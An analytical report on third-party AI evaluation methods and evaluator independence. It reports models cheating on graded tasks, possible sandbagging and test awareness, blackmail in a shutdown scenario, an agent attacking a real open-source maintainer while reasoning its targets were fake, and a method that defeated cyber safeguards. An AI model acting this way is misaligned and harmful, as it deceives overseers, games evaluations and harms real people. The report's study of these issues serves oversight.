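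Developers could also plant harmless faults in a copy of their monitoring system and count how many each evaluation team finds. This would help estimate how much evaluators miss, which the reports on real flaws can't do. The test would need several rounds with different kinds of fault, since a team might reliably spot bad code but fail to notice that nobody reads the alerts.

The burdens of these reviews also need measuring, including the developer's staff hours, delays, leaks, and the other tests that evaluators had to give up. METR had one person inside Anthropic in March and six in October. But OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", so preventing even one such incident might justify many reviews. To claim that benefit, an evaluator would have to show that a flaw it found could have led to a similar incident and that the company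 wasn't already about to find the flaw itself.

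## How much the tests can show

Even an evaluator who works on site and can read the company's files needs a test that can support the conclusion. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking what someone claims about a system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. The connection is easiest to make when a model succeeds. A model that breaks into a practice network can do at least that much, so the result sets what *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls a lower bound on ability. The case for releasing a model often rests on what it failed to do, but a failure sets no upper bound, because a better attempt might have worked.

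### Weak attempts and the harness

An agent that works for hours produces more text than it can take in at once, so some harnesses compress its earlier work into a summary, a step called compaction. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better in the company's simulated hacking exercises when the harness used compaction, so an evaluator whose harness lacked it would have underestimated the model's ability.

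The token budget can matter just as much. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the limit in its hacking exercises from 10 million tokens to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the highest budget. OpenAI concludes that such a score shows what the model did with that harness and budget, and that evaluators should not present it as the most the model can do.

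The right harness depends on the claim. To estimate the most a model can do, an evaluator should use the strongest set-up that a capable user would reasonably have. To compare two models, the evaluator should use the same tasks, scoring, budget and harness, or small set of harnesses, for both. METR does this for its time horizons, which makes them comparable but can understate the ability of a model that works best with a different harness.

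OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline with Codex, its own agent software, because customers are likely to use it. This is a sensible minimum, but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did much worse with Codex than with METR's harness, so the developer's tool is not always the strongest.

Tests of safeguards have to match the skill and resources of the attacker they represent. AISI's specialists found a single method that defeated GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards on every harmful request OpenAI had supplied, then used Codex to build a harness that applied the method automatically. Someone typing prompts by hand would have underestimated what an expert could do. But a test with an enormous budget is weak evidence of what an ordinary criminal could do, so the evaluator needs to state which attacker the budget represents.

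Elicitation can also make a score too high if evaluators tune and score on the same tasks. In its July 2026 guidance, NAAIMES, the international network of government institutes, recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets. The evaluator explores with two to five tasks, tunes the prompts and settings on another 70–80% of the tasks, and uses the remaining 20–30% only for the final result.

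This remedy leaves only 20 to 30 of every 100 tasks for the reported score. A model that solved 12 out of 24 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 31% to 69%, which is too wide for most decisions. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the number of tasks in each set matters more. Evaluators with few tasks may therefore have to write more to have enough for both tuning and measurement.

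### Whether a test measures what it names

A machine can easily mark a multiple-choice virology test. Judging whether a model's advice would rescue a failed experiment is much harder, but the answer is closer to what a biosecurity official wants to know. NAAIMES warns that automatic marking can push evaluators towards testing whatever a machine can score. It asks them to define the ability precisely, justify each choice of task, say what they left out, and check the machine's marks against human ones. Stanford HAI observes that a valid test of a broad ability such as "reasoning" or "intelligence" is much harder to design than a test of one specific task.

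Tests of scheming have faced the sharpest criticism on this point. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 report in which AISI found that many of these tests relied on anecdotes, lacked hypotheses and control conditions, and led to exaggerated conclusions. AISI compared the tests to studies in the 1970s in which researchers, excited by the idea of talking to apes, read too much into chimpanzees' use of sign language.

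In the best-known example, Anthropic researchers gave models access to a fictional man's emails, which showed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail, though newspapers reported the result as what an AI does under threat. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, explained that when a model found a harmless way out, such as emailing the chief executive, the researchers changed the prompt to rule it out.

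Lynch defended the experiment as a deliberately shocking demonstration of the risk. The experiment shows that a model can resort to blackmail when it has few other options, but it wasn't designed to show how often a model would do so in an office, and it can't. A control would make such a study more informative. For example, the researchers could give the model the same emails without the planned shutdown and see whether the blackmail stops.

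A good test can also become less informative once its questions are public. Developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model may then remember answers it could not have worked out. ISED, the Canadian ministry whose paper covers what evaluators should disclose, recommends keeping part of every test secret, which lets evaluators compare scores on the secret and published questions. ISED thinks the secret part must be large to help much, since developers can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training.

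### Chance

Suppose a model does nothing harmful in 300 test runs. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of 300 clean runs is

(1 − p)^300

which falls to 5% when p is about 0.01. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. In a million uses, a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, the evaluator would need about 30,000 clean runs.

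Even this assumes that the runs resemble real use. If the 300 runs are ten scenarios repeated 30 times each, they provide good evidence about those ten scenarios but much less about the situations a million users will create. To learn more about those situations, evaluators need more varied scenarios rather than more repetitions. They can also concentrate on situations where failure seems most likely, as long as they don't report the result as an average failure rate.

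An attacker who can try repeatedly is more likely to succeed. If a model solves a task on 5% of single tries, the chance that it fails 20 independent tries is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so it solves the task at least once 64% of the time. The 5% matters to a business that needs the right answer first time, but a thief who can keep trying cares about the 64% and the price. If each try costs $10, a success costs $200 on average. OpenAI recommends reporting this expected cost per success, because a model with a low success rate can still be dangerous if failed tries are cheap.

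The calculation does not apply to every model with an average score of 5%. A model may get that score by always solving the same five tasks out of 100 and never solving the others, in which case it would solve no more tasks in twenty tries than in one. Evaluators should therefore publish results for each task as well as the average, and say whether the headline figure counts single tries or the best of several.

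Small differences between models call for the same caution. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, for which the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%. A second model that gets 87 right may be no better. Comparing the two question by question is more sensitive than checking whether their intervals overlap, because both answered the same questions. But even if the second model got everything the first did plus four more, the evidence would be weak, because if two equally good models differed on four questions, all four would favor the same model one time in eight.

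### Models that cheat

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how cheating can ruin a measurement. METR had access that few outsiders get, though not to the model's internals. It could use the final checkpoint and a version without safeguards, read the raw chain of thought, and consult OpenAI's guide to setting up Codex and its updated answers to a questionnaire about company practices. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. In some tasks it used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests used to grade its work. In another it found hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

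METR could treat these attempts in three ways, and the results hardly resemble one another:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

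The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. It is this high because leaving out the runs in which the model cheated removed all the data for several of the long tasks that best distinguish strong models. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also noted that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The conclusion may well have been right, but METR's own measurement contributed little to it. A reader who saw only the conclusion might have assumed that an outside evaluator had measured the model's ability and found it safely low.

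A second inference in the report now looks weaker. METR was reassured that the model's bad habits were so visible, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse ones. It cited the company's monitoring, its willingness to report incidents, and its policy of not training the model to hide its reasoning. A few weeks later, OpenAI failed to notice the Hugging Face attack as it happened, although most of the agents involved ran on a different model. METR had warned that conventional pre-release testing could not establish whether models were learning to evade it.

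The AI Security Institute found that every model in one of its analyses tried to cheat on some cyber tests, with no clear relation between cheating and ability. The institute thinks that how a developer trains a model has a large effect on cheating. If so, cheating will not necessarily disappear or get worse as models improve, and developers can reduce it by changing how they train them.

The first remedy for cheating is to remove the opportunity. NAAIMES advises evaluators to cut off the internet where a task doesn't need it, isolate the test environment, and scan transcripts for cheating. People should check a sample of what the scanner finds. The evaluator should then publish the score with and without the disputed successes. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4, for example, fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after its reviewers removed the disputed successes, and readers could see why METR made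 such a large correction. When cheating invalidates most of the difficult tasks, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, the evaluator needs better tasks.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness can make even a good result hard to interpret. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by telling it that high scores might lead its developer to delete some of its knowledge or withhold it from release. The model still answered correctly. But according to OpenAI's playbook, 52% of those samples contained at least moderate signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, while none of the samples without such consequences did. The threat itself may have given the test away. GPT-5.5 may have answered correctly because it has no tendency to sandbag, or because it realised it was being tested for sandbagging.

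AISI had the same difficulty with a more reassuring result. In its tests, neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. But AISI cautioned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and could not rule out that the models behaved well because they knew they were being evaluated. Repeating the same scenarios would make it less likely that the result was due to chance, but would not address either limitation.

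Evaluators usually detect awareness by reading the model's reasoning, so they can miss awareness that the model doesn't write down. NAAIMES considers measuring this unspoken awareness an open research problem. For now, it asks evaluators to report any awareness they see and discuss how it might have affected the result. Apollo Research argues that evaluators need white-box access to deal with the problem properly. Signals inside the network might reveal awareness that doesn't appear in the text, but nobody has yet shown that this works reliably enough to correct a score.

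### The test that reached real people

In late July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and to deceive its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

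Nine out of 43 is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 misbehaves. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused accounts and material that an earlier agent had left online. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But the model sometimes broke the rules even when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

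Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that the people it was targeting were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this belief explained what it did. They summarised the record of the worst run up to the moment before the attack, as the original harness would have done, and added statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue from there in a simulation without internet access. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm anyone.

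After about four such statements, Mythos 5 usually gave the right answers, but its behaviour did not change. Even with 16 statements, it continued the attack in every observed run. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models in this experiment also often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

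This is a serious problem for any evaluation that relies on questions. A tester who asked Mythos 5 about the ethics of the situation would have received a sound answer but learned little about what it would do several hours into a difficult task. Evaluators need to run long tasks to observe that behaviour.

The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a person who used such an assistant would have had the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues identified supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewards finishing the task too heavily, but they had no access to Anthropic's training records to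 check.

They then built 100 simulated scenarios to see how widespread the behaviour was. The figures below are the shares of runs in which a model tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the test.

| Model | Share of runs | What complicates the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | It mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs, but identified one 45% of the time when asked |
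| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | It stated that the results from its tools were fake in 89% of runs |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | It often ran out of room before finishing |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | It stated that the results from its tools were fake in 24% of runs |
| Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | 1%, 0.3% and 0% | The more recent Claude models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did |
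| GPT-5.5 | 0% | When it stopped, the main reason it gave was a practical obstacle |

Two models scored zero for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or against the rules. GPT-5.5 mostly found it too difficult, so it might attack if the task were easier. Some of the fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to almost nothing for its successors may be real progress, but Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of it came from better alignment and how much from models getting better at spotting the test.

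The two kinds of awareness can bias a result in opposite directions. A model that thinks its victims are fake may attack more freely than it would in real life, so the test overstates the danger. A model that suspects an alignment test may hold back, so the test understates the danger. A model's claim that everything was simulated is not enough reason to dismiss an attack, because Mythos 5 said the same about real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation.

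### Running dangerous tests safely

AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to test the models' full capabilities. Both were normal practice. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Nobody was monitoring the runs live. The misconduct began on 25 July, but the security team did not notice suspicious traffic until 28 July. It then stopped all the runs within about an hour.

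Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* praises the thoroughness of AISI's report but asks why the institute was still running such tests without better monitoring four days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. The question is fair, because an institute that advises others on dangerous AI should have been among the first to stop and check. AISI was not the only evaluator to make such a mistake. Anthropic traced its own four incidents to tests built by a single outside partner, in which the models had internet access although their instructions said otherwise.

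AISI now requires a specific reason for internet access and is building finer controls on what agents can reach. It is also introducing monitors that can flag or block an action during a run, and extra checks that each task has a permitted solution. In a post about the October study, AISI (2026) states the general principle that the environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Telling a model to stay within bounds is still worthwhile, but the 3 attacks in 25 show that evaluators can't rely on it.

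Making these tests safer can make them less realistic. The October experiments were safe because another AI system invented the results of every action, and nothing reached the internet. But GPT-6 Astra detected the simulation so often that Järviniemi and colleagues left that model out of their replays of the incident. A closed network of real machines would probably be more convincing, and an approved list of downloads would provide the tools that agents legitimately need. Both take time and money, which matters to a small evaluator with a week to test a model.

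### Whether access counts as evidence

Within twelve days of developers promising to let evaluators into their offices, Brookings, an American think tank, had published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), which asks how anyone can ensure that the results will be useful. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol supports the objection in the title, since more access would not have fixed tasks that the model could cheat on.

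A few days later, though not in direct reply, Apollo Research argued for embedded evaluators on the grounds that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. On this view, evaluators can waste their access by using a poor method, but even a good method will miss some problems entirely if they have no access.

The two positions are compatible, and the evidence supports both. AISI's researchers found the model's reasoning crucial to understanding their incident. Without it, they would have known that Mythos 5 attacked a real project but not that it had convinced itself the maintainer was fake. Reading the reasoning also revealed the awareness behind GPT-5.5's good result. In these cases, evaluators learned from their access to the reasoning why they should trust a score less.

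### What evaluators could standardise now

Published scores are often hard to compare. The forum post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* criticizes people for citing scores side by side when the methods behind them differ. Three documents from 2026 try to make scores easier to compare, but each leaves a different gap.

| Subject | OpenAI | NAAIMES | ISED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Tests of capability and safeguards, and comparisons between models | Automated tests, mostly of capability | Evaluations in general |
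| Set-up | Harness, tools, budget and cost per success | Settings, safeguards and every change made while tuning | Model version, settings and prompts |
| Uncertainty | No advice on confidence intervals | Repeated trials and a measure of uncertainty | A confidence interval for almost every result |
| Cheating | Check every time and explain how it changed the score | Scan transcripts and check the scanner against people | Not covered |
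| Evaluation awareness | Check for it and report how | Report it and discuss its effect | Not covered |
| Evaluator's conflicts of interest | Not covered | Not covered | Disclose them |

OpenAI's advice is the most useful for testing agents because it treats the harness as part of the result. The network gives the best instructions for tuning and record-keeping. It wants evaluators to keep full logs, including those of any AI system that graded the answers, with the exact model version and provider. ISED gives the most thought to readers, who need to know whether a test represents an ordinary customer, a specialist or a criminal trying the same question in hundreds of ways.

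All three are weak on the kind of test that mattered most in the summer of 2026. OpenAI explicitly sets aside tests of misalignment. NAAIMES excludes agents and tests of how a model tends to behave. ISED's principles apply to both but are too general for an evaluator to design a test from them. This partly reflects the state of knowledge. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) report in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI* that a Brookings and Carnegie Mellon University workshop on the subject found many existing practices ill-suited to systems that act on their own over time. Anka Reuel told NPR that each step from a model to a system to several interacting agents also adds sources of variation.

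Evaluators do not need to solve those problems before they agree on what to report. A common form could already require:

- the claim under test, and the kind of user or attacker the test represents
- the exact model version, provider, harness, tools and safeguards
- the budget, the number of tasks and tries, and whether the score was still rising at the limit
- a confidence interval, and the results for each task where publication is safe
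- the score with suspected cheating counted as failure, counted as success and left out
- the number of refusals, and how often the model said it suspected a test
- the access and time the evaluator had, who paid, and what the report leaves out

Most of this information takes little extra work to provide, because a careful evaluator collects it anyway, but some of it would be dangerous to publish in full. ISED suggests three layers of disclosure: the public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as the government institutes get more, and the developer gets the details of any weakness it has to fix. If an evaluator can't release a set of questions about biological weapons, for example, it can still explain how it wrote and checked them.

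Requiring a single harness or a universal pass mark would be premature. A fixed harness soon underrates models that work differently, and a pass mark would give developers a reason to train for the test. ISED warns that rigid templates can encourage gaming, though it expects evaluators to use templates more and points to one that CAISI has already produced. A sensible first step would be to standardize the facts that every report should contain and leave evaluators free to change their methods when one stops working, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol.

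## Whether evaluators can be independent of the companies they test

Even with a sound test, an evaluator can choose not to look hard for problems or can understate a bad result, and developers have several ways to encourage this. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) defines an evaluation as independent if the evaluators can choose their methods, interpret the results and publish them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. The evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep working from one year to the next. An organisation that takes no money from AI companies can therefore fall short if it depends on them for access to the models.

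### Fees, free use and the next invitation

Apollo Research charges the developers whose models it tests. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that Apollo generally asks for fair market value because evaluators deserve proper pay, as in older assessment industries. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the outcome. It accepts no grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and anyone with a financial interest in a company must stay out of that company's evaluation. In January 2026, Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose.

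These rules prevent a developer from paying more for a good result, but an evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer still knows that a harsh report may lose it the next contract. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites research on financial auditing in which such incentives biased findings in favour of management.

An evaluator's other business with a company can threaten its independence more than the evaluation fee does. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would supply embedded evaluators, who would have employee-like access. Accenture was already working with another part of Anthropic to encourage businesses to adopt Anthropic's AI tools. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned the potential conflict of interest. Anthropic did not respond to NPR's request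 for comment, and Accenture pointed to the press releases. An Accenture evaluator who reported a serious fault could hurt a product that colleagues were promoting, much as Arthur Andersen's auditors could have endangered their firm's consulting work for Enron. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, published that month, would rule out such an arrangement.

METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It lists the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute among its supporters. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

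METR accepts free use of the companies' models, and calls the amount significant. It investigated the Hugging Face attack without a fee but with about $400,000 in credits from OpenAI. METR's donations could have covered the credits, but only OpenAI could provide the transcripts, just as only a developer can provide its unreleased models. METR disclosed in a report that its work with non-public models and its free use of products incentivize a "cordial relationship with AI companies".

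Adan and colleagues draw on the researcher Meredith Whittaker's idea of structural capture, in which researchers who rely on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might end their access, even if nobody asks them to. When they assess who controls an evaluation's resources, they count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for the period it covers, but credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control, since the provider can withdraw them.

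This kind of pressure is hard to document because an evaluator who softens a sentence leaves no public record of the harsher version. A company's response to a critical report is better evidence. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access in August 2026, three months after METR criticised the company's risk report. But METR is unusually prominent, and a company might find it easier to drop a small, little-known evaluator.

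### Contracts and control of publication

A contract can limit an evaluator before the work starts. Charnock and colleagues recommend that both sides agree on access rights in advance, so that the developer can't restrict access or block further questions after a worrying discovery. They also warn that a developer with too much control over an evaluator's notes and records could undermine the assessment. The summer's review of OpenAI's monitoring carried this risk because the two researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building.

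A company can also mislead the public by choosing which results to publish, even if every result is accurate. LM Arena runs a popular ranking of chatbots, based on users' votes for the better of two answers. In 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by researchers at Cohere and several universities, accused it of letting large developers test many versions of their models privately and retract low scores. According to BetaKit's *Cohere Labs head calls “unreliable” AI leaderboard rankings a “crisis” in the field*, the researchers found that Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

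If all 27 of Meta's private versions had been equally good, the highest score would still, by chance, have been about two standard errors above their true level on average. The versions presumably differed in quality too, so part of any advantage would have been real. LM Arena denied treating developers unfairly, said the paper contained factual errors, and noted that its policy on private tests had long been public. Cohere competes with Meta, so its researchers also had a conflict of interest. They proposed limiting the number of private versions and banning the retraction of scores. Both changes would help regardless of which side was right about the past.

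Redactions can also limit what an evaluator shares, even when it is free to reach its own conclusions. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions" in its study of research speed, according to ETV Bharat. But NDTV reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

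Evaluators also depend on a company's staff to explain its systems and tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A spokesperson told CNBC they had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

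The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak, formerly the technical contact for the outside team investigating the Hugging Face attack, said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni also believes he was fired over his communication with evaluators. He wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

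The two accounts are at least partly compatible. An employee could break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know, and the dispute would then be about whether the rule was reasonable. To judge, an outsider would need to see the messages, the policy and the terms agreed with METR.

Whoever is right, other employees may now be more cautious. The contracts OpenAI signed in November will not reassure them much, since Apollo's team may talk freely only to staff on an approved list. The Forum's letter asks for frank conversations with staff, but its retaliation clause protects only the evaluators. A company could protect its employees too by telling them in writing what they may discuss with an evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who keeps to those terms.

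### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' industry group, has published a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for an independent evaluation. Adan and colleagues summarise its conditions on access, resources and autonomy. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes those on control and conflicts of interest. The main conditions are:

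- control (section 2.2): the company that provides the system "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator"
- autonomy: the evaluator decides the scope and methods, and how to present the results
- access: the evaluator can at least put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally examine its internals
- resources: the evaluator has enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time
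- transparency: the evaluator explains its methods
- conflicts of interest (section 2.4): the evaluator clearly discloses any that are relevant, such as shares in the company or staff who also work for it

A checklist turns these conditions into questions for the evaluator to answer. The AI Evaluator Forum names Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters. At least two of them helped write the checklist. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who chairs the Forum, is the first-named author, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) notes that METR staff contributed.

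SecureBio had four days to test GPT-6 Astra. In its AEF-1 disclosure, it reported this limit, said it had reduced the scope of its assessment, and noted that, according to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. The disclosure let readers see how rushed the test had been, but following the standard did not get SecureBio more time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal duty would change this.

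Adan and colleagues make the related criticism that AEF-1 applies to evaluators who already have access, while many would-be evaluators can't get enough access to reach that stage. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents by the network of government institutes, Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running any of the models. Kenya's institute may be entirely independent of the AI companies, but the published record doesn't show whether it could have repeated the test alone.

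Adan and colleagues also examined twelve African evaluation projects. Evaluators who designed the work but did not control its computers, funding or model access never had more than partial independence. Most of the evidence comes from public documents, so it may miss informal arrangements.

### What the AEF-1 checklist misses

In a blog post on 28 November 2026, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argued that the Forum's members have substantial ties to the AI industry through billionaires, their charitable foundations and staff who move between evaluators and companies. People involved in the project then referred him to AEF-1. He replied in a second post on 3 December that the standard has "glaring loopholes" and ignores what other fields have learned about conflicts of interest. Nearly all of the standard's 39 references are about AI, and by his count about a third are to the authors' own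 work.

His strongest criticism is that the checklist's question about employment covers only people who work on the evaluation and "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, counts competing interests from the four years before an author submits a paper.

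Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

- One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic's research speed was in talks with Anthropic about a job.
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and worked on its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his recent employment.
- Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, contributed to the system card for GPT-4o, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model.

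The text of the standard is stricter than its checklist. Section 2.4 requires disclosure of potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, and negotiating for a job with the company under assessment is plainly one. METR seems to have read it that way, since it disclosed the job talks in its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them. But Cunningham's case suggests that a relevant fact can go unmentioned when no question covers it. The Forum could solve this by extending the question to the past four years and any current job talks.

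Disclosing a conflict of interest also does not remove the person from the team. California's AB 1405 will bar the auditors it covers from seeking a job with the company during the audit. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let experts with a relevant tie join a discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. An evaluator could similarly let someone who is discussing a job with the company explain how a system works but not help write the conclusions.

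The field is so small that a ban on everyone with past ties to the companies would probably exclude many qualified evaluators. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. Limiting the ban to recent ties and setting a rule on who writes the conclusions would exclude fewer of them.

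Bak-Coleman's point about competitors is correct but less well supported. Section 2.2 bars control by the company under evaluation, so it would not stop Anthropic from controlling an evaluator that tests OpenAI. His example is Goodfire. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI chose it as an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still owns its shares, section 2.4 would require Goodfire to disclose them. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The effect of such a stake is also hard to predict. As a competitor, Anthropic might welcome bad news about OpenAI, but as an investor it would want Goodfire to keep OpenAI as a client.

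For family members, the checklist covers shares held directly by a spouse, partner or dependant. Bak-Coleman imagines a man who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, founds an evaluator with money from their father's charity, and then assesses the company while she offers him a job there. He argues that no specific question would catch any of this. The general duty to disclose should still cover it, and evaluators can volunteer such facts. METR, for example, has disclosed that some people on a project had close personal relationships with AI company staff and that it shares a research centre with some of those staff. It now has a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs the skills it needs against potential bias.

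Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 does not require disclosure when a foundation or wealthy individual funds an evaluator and owns part of a company it tests. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, gave $600,000 in January 2025 to Epoch AI, a research non-profit that measures AI progress, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. Such a donor has less power than a developer because he can't withhold a model, and he may give the money because he worries about the technology. But readers of the evaluator's findings should be able to find out about both interests. METR publicly lists many of its donors but not what they own.

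Evaluators may also hold shares. Epoch invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor companies, and says that any gains would help it do more when its work matters most. Apollo's rule would remove an individual with such an interest from an evaluation. An organisation can't step aside from its own evaluation, so it would have to sell the shares or turn down the work. Epoch discloses its investments, which helps, but a broad index fund would create less of a conflict than choosing to invest in AI companies.

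Bak-Coleman's last objection, that AEF-1 cannot deal with the promise of future access, is the hardest to answer. Evaluators can disclose that they hope for another invitation, but a standard that binds only evaluators can't require a developer to send one. Such a requirement would have to bind the developer, through a law or a contract that guarantees several evaluations in advance.

### Who could pay instead

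Each way of funding evaluators removes some pressures and leaves others.

| Model | Example | Who controls the money | Main remaining pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client pays | Apollo Research | The developer | The evaluator wants another contract |
| Philanthropy | METR | Donors | Donors may lose interest or own AI shares |
| A mixture | Epoch AI | Donors and clients | Some clients develop the models it measures |
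| Pooled industry fund | Koivula and Tlaie's proposal | An independent non-profit | Companies may leave or influence the fund's rules |
| Levy | The fee that funds oversight of American auditors | A public body | Companies lobby over the rate and the rules |
| State budget | UK AI Security Institute | The government | Political priorities change |

METR is funded by donations, so it doesn't depend on clients, but not every evaluator can attract as many donors. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* recommends that no evaluator depend on a single funder and that AI companies hold no seats on evaluators' boards. In 2026, Epoch listed about $26.7 million in donations of $70,000 or more. About 98% came from one foundation, Coefficient Giving, largely in a single grant that may cover several years. If the foundation changed its priorities, Epoch would find it hard to replace the money.

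Epoch also has contracts with developers. In 2025 and 2026 these included model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI, and an audit for OpenAI of the data in FrontierMath, a mathematics test the two had developed together. Before accepting a project, Epoch considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It also tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that donors don't subsidise its clients. Commercial income makes Epoch less dependent on Coefficient Giving but more dependent on the companies whose progress it measures.

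Koivula and Tlaie want the leading developers to pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. On 2025 figures, that would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, which they compare to what large American companies pay for financial audits. This would cover a lot of auditing, since Brundage and colleagues estimate that even the most demanding AI audits would cost several million dollars a year.

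An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors could report attempted interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. Assessors would also have to stop assessing a company after a set period, to keep them from becoming too close to its staff. However, new assessors need time to understand a company's systems, as the Hugging Face investigators did.

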